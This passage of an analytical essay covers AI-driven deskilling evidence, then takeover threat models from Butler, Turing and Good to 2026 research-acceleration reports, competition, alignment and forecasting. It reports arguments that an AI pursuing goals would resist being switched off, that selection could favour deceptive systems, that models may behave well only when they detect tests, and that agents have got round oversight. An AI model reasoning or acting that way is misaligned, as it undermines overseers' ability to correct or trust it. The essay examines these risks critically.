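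Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found much larger losses over a longer period. Using 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county, they compared how scores changed among pupils who started using AI and, over the same months, among pupils who never used it. Within six months, AI raised homework scores by 18 per cent and lowered scores in monthly closed-book exams by 20 per cent. Scores eventually fell by 24 per cent in the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent in the college entrance exam, but the full loss took about two years to appear. If this is right, hour-long experiments miss most of the harm.

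Losses this large are hard to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, 14 times the typical effect of an educational programme. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects roughly doubles the figure, but even half of it would be enormous. The pupils also chose when to start using AI, and reported the date in a survey. A pupil who loses interest in school may start copying his homework from a chatbot in the same month, and his exam marks would have fallen even without it.

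Even so, the Chinese and American results fit together fairly well, because the harm seems to come from skipping the work. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. The Chinese pupils could stop when their homework was done, and AI cut the average assignment from 64 minutes to 45. Most of the loss occurred among pupils who finished exceptionally fast with high marks and were presumably copying. AI users did about as well in exams as non-users when they spent as long on their homework.

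This also explains why the design of a tutor matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that discouraged learners from simply taking answers, for example by withholding them or requiring notes. Later test scores were higher in four of them. Across 14 earlier studies of AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies tested specially built tutors, though, so the average may overstate the benefit of the chatbots that students actually use.

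University grades show little change so far. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. If students were using AI to get high marks without learning, grades should have risen faster in courses with take-home essays than in courses with in-class exams. Any such effect was small, and its size depended on how the researchers adjusted for the pandemic. However, students can learn less and still get the same essay grades, so these records can't rule out the losses found in China.

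### Experts who lose a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the centres did not use it, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent.

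The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busy doctors may look less carefully. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below the rate before the centres introduced it. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, and seems a simpler explanation than the decline in skill that Budzyń and colleagues think occurred, although they did adjust for patients' age and sex.

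A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of patients in the three phases. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' last rate was not detectably different from their first. By then these doctors had on average 17 more months of experience, so they might have missed some learning even though their rate held steady.

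Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Someone who usually has help might keep the skill but pay less attention on days without help, then recover once the help is permanently gone.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and also found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a concern separate from skill loss, that the AI may distract doctors while it is on. They found invasive cancer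 more than twice as often with the AI off, perhaps because its marks drew their eyes to trivial growths.

Results from other professions are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. They also cite Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who found that programmers learned unfamiliar software tools less well with AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that prior use of AI did no detectable harm once people lost access to it, and that less educated participants kept some of their gains. But the researchers tested participants immediately, with questions about the task they had just done, so the result provides little evidence about lasting skill.

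After the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, professionals began to study with similar programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that the moves became clearly better after machines surpassed people. Players also tried more moves that no one had recorded before, though they may have copied some of these from the programs.

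Go professionals can't consult a program during a match, so they have a strong reason to learn from it beforehand. Pupils also take exams alone, but the exams may be months away, and they get marks for copied homework this week.

### Less effort and less attention

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. The people without tools were better at quoting from their own essays.

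William Whewell's railway passenger uses his legs less than a walker does, but this does not show that the journey has weakened them. Testing that would require making him walk. Kosmyna and colleagues ran a similar test in a fourth session, when people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain connectivity rose but did not reach the level of the people who had written unaided from the start. However, those people had already had three sessions of practice at writing unaided, and only 18 participants took part in the fourth session.

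*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the study for making too many comparisons with too few people. If researchers make a hundred comparisons and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive in each, they should expect about five false positives even if there are no real differences. The critics also found that the study contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Kosmyna has said that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deep engagement or overload. So the study gives some evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but hardly any that their brains are worse afterwards.

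For office work, the best-known evidence is a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that 319 workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they had done. But people are poor judges of how hard they have thought, and someone who trusts a chatbot to tidy up an email may be right not to think much about it. In another survey, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the young. However, people who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same pattern even if using AI did not weaken their thinking.

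### From a lost skill to a weaker species

Krishnamurti's version of the claim goes well beyond the loss of one skill. Drivers who always follow a satellite navigator may forget how to find their own way, but they can still argue about politics or plan a holiday. To show that general ability had declined, researchers would have to assign some people to rely on AI for years and others to do without it, then test both groups on tasks neither had used AI for. Nobody has done this. Liu and colleagues come closest with their finding about persistence, because a person who gives up easily will do badly at many things, but they tested participants only on the kind of problem the participants had just been doing.

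The limited evidence on general ability mostly concerns older technology. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin found that people who used computers, smartphones and the internet were less likely to show cognitive decline. This may be partly because people whose memory is failing stop using computers. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if using these devices generally weakened the mind.

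None of these experiments can test whether minds decline over generations, because the longest lasted only a few years and each measured the people who used the machine, not their descendants. Butler thought that living things inherit their ancestors' habits, so for him a lazy generation could have feebler children. Biologists have since rejected this idea. A blacksmith's children are not born with his muscles, and parents who let a chatbot do their thinking do not pass on weaker brains as a result.

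Natural selection could still weaken the mind if machines made intelligence useless for surviving and raising children. Harmful mutations that it now removes might then build up, but this would take many generations. Scores on intelligence tests can change much faster for other reasons. They rose in many countries during the twentieth century, while machines took over more work, and have since fallen in some. In a 2018 study of Norwegian conscripts, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall among brothers within families, which points to changes in upbringing, schooling or habits rather than in genes. The fall began in the 1990s, long before chatbots.

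A society can also lose abilities without any biological change, possibly within a lifetime, if each generation teaches less than it learned. A teacher who has never written a proof without help will find it hard to teach anyone else to do so. The people in Forster's story lost the ability to mend the Machine in this way.

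## Could machines take control from the people who build them?

The people in Forster's story lose control of their Machine through neglect, and it never turns against them. Butler had feared that machines would come to rule, but he explained how this might happen mostly by analogy. From the 1950s, some specialists took up his fear and tried to explain how it might come true.

### What Turing and Good added to Butler

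In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questioned the common belief that people cannot make a machine think for them. He proposed giving a machine a memory and having a teacher educate it by pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain. Such a machine could improve with experience, whereas Butler's engines improved only when people built better ones. Turing thought these machines would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. That is a reason to expect them to accumulate knowledge, but libraries also accumulate knowledge without outstripping people. Turing then turned to machines taking control, as in *Erewhon*, without explaining how they would do it. In a BBC talk the same year, he imagined people keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we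 should still feel humbled.

I. J. Good suggested that progress might speed up because machines could design ever better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". He had described this by 1959, in a passage included in the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). Butler's professor described machines that needed people at every step, to choose the better ones and pay for them. In Good's version, people are needed only for the first step, and their slowness doesn't limit progress after that. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In his better-known 1965 paper, he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

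Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on programs that improve themselves. Minsky wrote that such a program would need some understanding of how it solves problems and the ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. This would be a large step beyond the programs of 1966, which could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky saw no inherent reason why this limit should last, and he was unsure whether people would keep control once it was overcome.

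In 1970 Good thought Turing's remedy, switching off the power, would fail because the machine would be giving advice long before anyone wanted to switch it off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". He concluded that people must watch the machine's motives, as they should with politicians.

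Butler called machines cunning only as a figure of speech, but Good's machine really does scheme, so he needs to explain why it would want to stay on. Later writers explained that a machine with almost any goal, even proving theorems, has a reason to prevent being switched off, because it cannot pursue the goal while it is off. It needs no love of life to have this reason. This applies to a machine that plans far ahead for a lasting goal, but one that only finishes its current task might have no reason to stay on afterward.

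Good also considered whether a world of machines would be worth having, and his answer was close to the ending of George Eliot's piece. If the machines were not conscious, he wrote, their society would be complex and interesting but pointless, since nobody would be there to take an interest. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he added was better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

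### The arithmetic of an explosion

If the first generation of machines designed by machines takes two years, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes less than a day and a half. The total time stays under four years however many generations there are, so the result is an explosion. If each generation instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the tenth takes more than ten years and the first ten together take about 52. There is then no explosion, even though machines are still designing better machines.

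If the first generation takes *T* years and each one takes *r* times as long as the last, the total is *T*/(1 − *r*) years when *r* is less than 1. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Even a small speed-up keeps the total finite. If *T* is 2 and *r* is 0.9, every generation arrives within 20 years.

If each generation does research *s* times as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work, then *r* = *d*/*s*. Doubling the speed of research halves the time to the next improvement only if improvements don't get harder. If each improvement takes 2.4 times as much work as the last, the same doubling gives an *r* of 1.2, and progress slows down.

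In many fields, improvements get harder to make over time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad has used such evidence to argue that Good's intelligence explosion is unlikely. But Good's machines would also add to the number of researchers, since anyone with enough computers could run many copies of one.

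The sum counts generations but leaves out how much better each one is. If the first adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the last, infinitely many generations add only 20 points. Neither Butler nor Good solved this problem of limits. Training a machine also takes time, however clever its designer. If no generation can take less than a month, the time between generations stops halving at the sixth, and a new machine then arrives every month, which would still be far too fast for most governments to keep up with.

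### How fast AI research was moving in 2026

AI companies now use their models to help build better ones, so researchers can look for signs of which case holds. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of it. But the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

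Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing this evidence might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

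Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress only doubled. They may have overrated their own productivity, or AI may speed up only part of the work. If 45 per cent of the time it takes to improve a model goes on things AI does not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, then making the rest 12 times faster only about doubles the overall pace. Even an unlimited speedup of the rest could not raise the pace above 2.2 times unless someone shortened the waiting. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

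The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it started training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, so it may have been getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Nostalgebraist also describes Anthropic's scores as rising along a roughly straight line since the change. If each generation of models were speeding up the development of the next,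 the line should keep getting steeper, though a year of noisy scores is limited evidence.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing the mathematical results of 2026. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right continuation rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

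In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a score of about 0.70. OpenAI's score would fall from 0.76 to that level in under five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

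OpenAI attributes the sevenfold jump mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although a jump that large sounds like the start of an explosion. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks it is what one would expect after OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspected some of the jump was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the set of unseen text is small. The text is also partly unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where that floor is.

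A better test of Good's first step is to ask AI to do original research. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two attempts. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

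AI does better at refining existing methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites a system that made one widely used piece of chip-level code over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Expert engineers described the result as much the same strategy carried out better. By contrast, people devised Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's numbers during training. It cut the time for a standard training task by 21 per cent and could be useful in training many other models.

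There may also be a limit on how much AI can discover by thinking harder. Many improvements help large models a great deal but hardly help small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. Part of what looks like progress in ideas would then come from bigger computers, which an AI cannot get just by thinking harder. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computers do not grow much in that time. He is guessing about how companies measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

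So AI was making human researchers faster in 2026, but Good's explosion requires AI to do research without them. The acceleration supports *s* somewhat but is little evidence about *d*. In METR's *Notes*, a summary of work by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham raises the same question of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Pachocki argues that pretraining research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, perhaps in 2027. He admits that this research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and *d* is likely to be large where research relies on experiments.

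### Losing control through competition

Machines might also take over without an intelligence explosion. Butler's mill owner buys the faster loom because his rival has one, and the argument would work just as well if looms improved slowly. Two recent papers develop this idea in different ways.

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that non-living things can evolve if they vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies train many versions, build on the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects that companies and armies under pressure will favour systems that get results with little supervision, and thinks this will reward systems that deceive people and gain power. He tries to show that selection would therefore lead AI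 towards supremacy. Butler had explained how people select machines for usefulness, but his example of the tobacco pipe showed that such selection need not have this result.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that developing AI is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Animals evolved to look after themselves because nobody was choosing which ones bred. A breeder who chooses only gentle dogs gets gentle dogs, even if he competes fiercely with other breeders. Most customers similarly want an obedient AI. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI would be dangerous if it went feral and began to copy itself without supervision.

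This seems right about animal drives, which AI has no particular reason to share. But a breeder can see whether a dog bites, whereas developers who keep the models that pass their tests will also keep a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if the machines have no bad motives. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed, and one that depends on soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI does most of the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken. Each employer switches to AI because it is cheaper, and the companies that profit can use the money to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose power because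 nobody depended on them any more. This explains how useful machines could end up in charge much better than the view of Butler's professor, who thought people would lose power because they depended on machines.

| | Butler's professor, 1872 | Hendrycks, 2023 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people keep adopting machines | Anyone who refuses loses to his competitors | The same, for companies and armies | The same, for companies, states and culture |
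| What competition does to the machines | Makes them more useful and self-acting | Favours those that deceive and gain power | They may stay obedient |
| How people lose control | They cannot live without machines | Selfish machines outcompete them | Institutions no longer need them |
| What to do | Destroy recent machines and forbid new ones | Shape AI's motives, limit its actions and get rivals to cooperate | Track human influence and coordinate to protect it |

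Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that the outcome the paper describes would probably not happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its users intend. He argued that people could then ask their own systems where events were leading and act on the answer. He worried more about a small group using AI to seize power.

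Good advice would help, but Butler's mill owner already knows what is happening and still has to buy the loom to keep up with his rivals. He needs a rule that binds them too. Governments have made such rules, as Britain did in the nineteenth century when it limited working hours in mills despite the competition between their owners. So *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a real pressure, but people could resist it if they noticed it while they still had votes.

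In a 1966 passage quoted in lukeprog's timeline, a writer named Cade applied Butler's argument about competition to Dubarle's governing machine. He argued that limiting the data a country's machine receives makes it less useful, but that setting no limit effectively hands it control. He expected major nations to have to choose between surrendering to "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that had already done so. Like Dubarle, he assumed that the country with the best adviser wins, although a country also needs factories and soldiers. With that qualification, this is probably the hardest version of the competition argument to answer, because no government stands above the nations to restrain them.

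### The moral sense of a machine

Butler's professor thought it would never be safe to trust much to a machine's moral sense, but gave no reason. Research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, has since found several. Developers cannot write good motives directly into a large language model. After pretraining, they mostly reward it for answers and actions that score well, and it may learn to get the score in ways they did not want. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has warned that a badly designed reward system can directly cause a model to chase scores or acquire the wrong goals, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

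Some of Anthropic's measurements look reassuring. On its automated scale, where a lower number means less misaligned behaviour, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, and the larger models had the lower scores. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. The lower scores could therefore partly reflect models behaving better when they recognise a test. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues report the same trend in awareness. They had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake.

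AI companies have also disclosed several cases in which their agents got round human oversight. The professor, though, feared the speed at which machines were becoming something else, not any machine that already existed. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research addresses much the same concern. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a model is safe only because it cannot do much harm, it becomes less safe as it improves, unless the methods of checking it improve too.

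None of this justifies the professor's "never". People cannot see one another's motives directly either, and they manage with references, audits and the option of dismissal. Unlike employers, a model's developers can also read its internal numbers, though at present they understand only a little of what they read.

### A ban, a delay and a fortnight's wait

Butler's professor wanted people to act early, because the more they relied on machines, the more they would suffer from giving them up. His countrymen destroyed 271 years' worth of inventions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much smaller step. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei still thinks stopping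 AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build it first. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may put off dangerous abilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's rivals do not have to wait, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

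Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This rule causes little delay now but would slow an explosion a great deal. In the halving example, the first five generations take nearly four years, and waiting 14 days after each adds only ten weeks. But the wait also limits generations to about 26 a year, so infinitely many no longer fit into four years. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company, and a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year. These figures assume that research stops during the wait, but a company could presumably continue it with older models.

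Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer part of this criticism, and Amodei wants the law to require them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic hopes to set an example by being both careful and first, but trying to be first gives its rivals a reason to go faster too. Butler's professor could have made the same complaint about a mill owner who bought the fastest loom to show others how to run it safely.

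A limit that everyone observed would avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide what to measure. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of log-perplexity and other measurements that none will cross until people can monitor AI better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight, but thinks log-perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and its o3 scored 0.902, so a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Yet o3 was the more capable model, with 149 points against 137 on a general index of ability. Its advantage came largely from training after pretraining. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more of that later training, which has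 its own alignment problems.

The Erewhonians had similar trouble choosing their cut-off date, which they settled after arguing about a laundry mangle. A crude rule may still be better than none, as long as the people it binds cannot easily get round it, which is why Kaplan would combine several measures.

The Erewhonians also seem to have had no foreign rivals. Amodei first called for a general slowdown in September 2026, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei estimates that American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so even if they all kept to the same delay, they could not wait much longer than that without losing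 their lead, unless they persuaded China to wait as well.

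## How accurate were the warnings, and how much should they count?

The value of a few months' delay depends on how soon machines will surpass people, and most of the early warnings gave no date. In 1847 Thornton only asked who knew what perfected machines might do. Butler wrote in his 1863 letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full, that the outcome was "simply a question of time". In *Erewhon*, only the professor's opponents suggest a number. They see no need to worry because they think the revolution is unlikely to come within ten thousand years, "or ten times that".

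A warning that doesn't say when machines will surpass people can never be proved false, because there is always more time for it to come true. For the same reason, its author deserves little credit if it does come true.

### Krishnamurti's dates

Krishnamurti took the risk of giving dates, and none of these five forecasts came true on time.

| When and where | Forecast | Due | Position at that date |
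|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay, December 1958 | Machines will do efficiently whatever a human mind can do | 1968 to 1978 | Computers still lost to the best chess players |
| New Delhi, November 1981 | Mechanical intelligence will outdo man | About 1991 | Computers still lost to the best chess players |
| Madras, 1981 | His listeners will be unemployed | 1991 to 1996 | Computers had not caused mass unemployment |
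| Rajghat, November 1985 | Artificial intelligence will have arrived | 2000 | A computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could keep up an ordinary conversation |
| Madras, January 1986 | Genetic engineering and the computer will meet | About 1988 | The project to read the whole human genome had not begun |

He kept pushing back his predicted date. In 1958 he said it was ten to twenty years away, in 1981 about ten, and in 1985 fifteen. He may have got the later dates partly from the computer experts he talked to.

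If machines outdo people at all mental work in 2027, the earliest year that many forecasters now take seriously, the wait from 1958 would be 69 years, about three and a half to seven times as long as Krishnamurti expected. The wait from 1872, when *Erewhon* came out, would be 155 years, and the professor's opponents would have overestimated it more than sixtyfold. Krishnamurti's estimate would be much closer, though he had the advantage that electronic computers already existed.

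As late as 2024, one could reasonably say that most of his predictions had not come true. Language models could already write passable poems and essays, but human culture continued as before, and many philosophers thought a machine with general intelligence was unlikely or impossible.

That judgement's claim about machines is now out of date. By 2026 computers did most of the mental work he had named, from writing poems to finding theorems, often better than most people. Progress in mathematics was especially fast. Shapira (2026), in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, discussed an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months later.

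The part about people is still true. Most adults who want work still have it, and nobody has shown that people in general have become the "zombies" he expected.

### Forecasts from late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In November 2026 its forecasters sharply shortened their estimates of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

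The group's dates had shifted considerably within a year. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had earlier moved their forecast for fully automated programming from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to about 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own middle estimate for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

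They changed their minds in November mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by then was less than 4 per cent, and they have not worked out where the model went wrong.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence surprises them. But one of their new estimates, February 2027, is doubtful because it comes from the same model that had just failed, after they discarded every run that did not match METR's finding. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

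Others who take the danger seriously expect a longer wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Unlike Butler's warning, these forecasts can be proved wrong within their authors' lifetimes.

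### Did specialists do better?

Specialists have also been wrong about timing. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. Machines did not do this convincingly until the 2020s.

For some years, people who doubted that specialists had any advantage could cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The study used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they classified as expert with the 33 they classified as non-expert.

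Experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions. About 34 per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

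The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

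AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* divides people who made predictions from 2000 onwards into four groups. The median predicted date for human-level AI was 2033 among researchers working towards general AI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The paper also includes a new analysis by Armstrong, which found that half of the "everyone else" group put AI more than 75 years away. He warns that the data are very sparse, but they give no sign that outsiders were more easily alarmed than specialists. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, futurists and researchers working towards general AI will have been the most accurate groups, and outsiders the least.

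Enthusiasts did badly in the early decades, however. AI Impacts (2015) notes that the six earliest predictions in the collection all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait predicted across the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so 1.6 per cent of the time, or (½)⁶.

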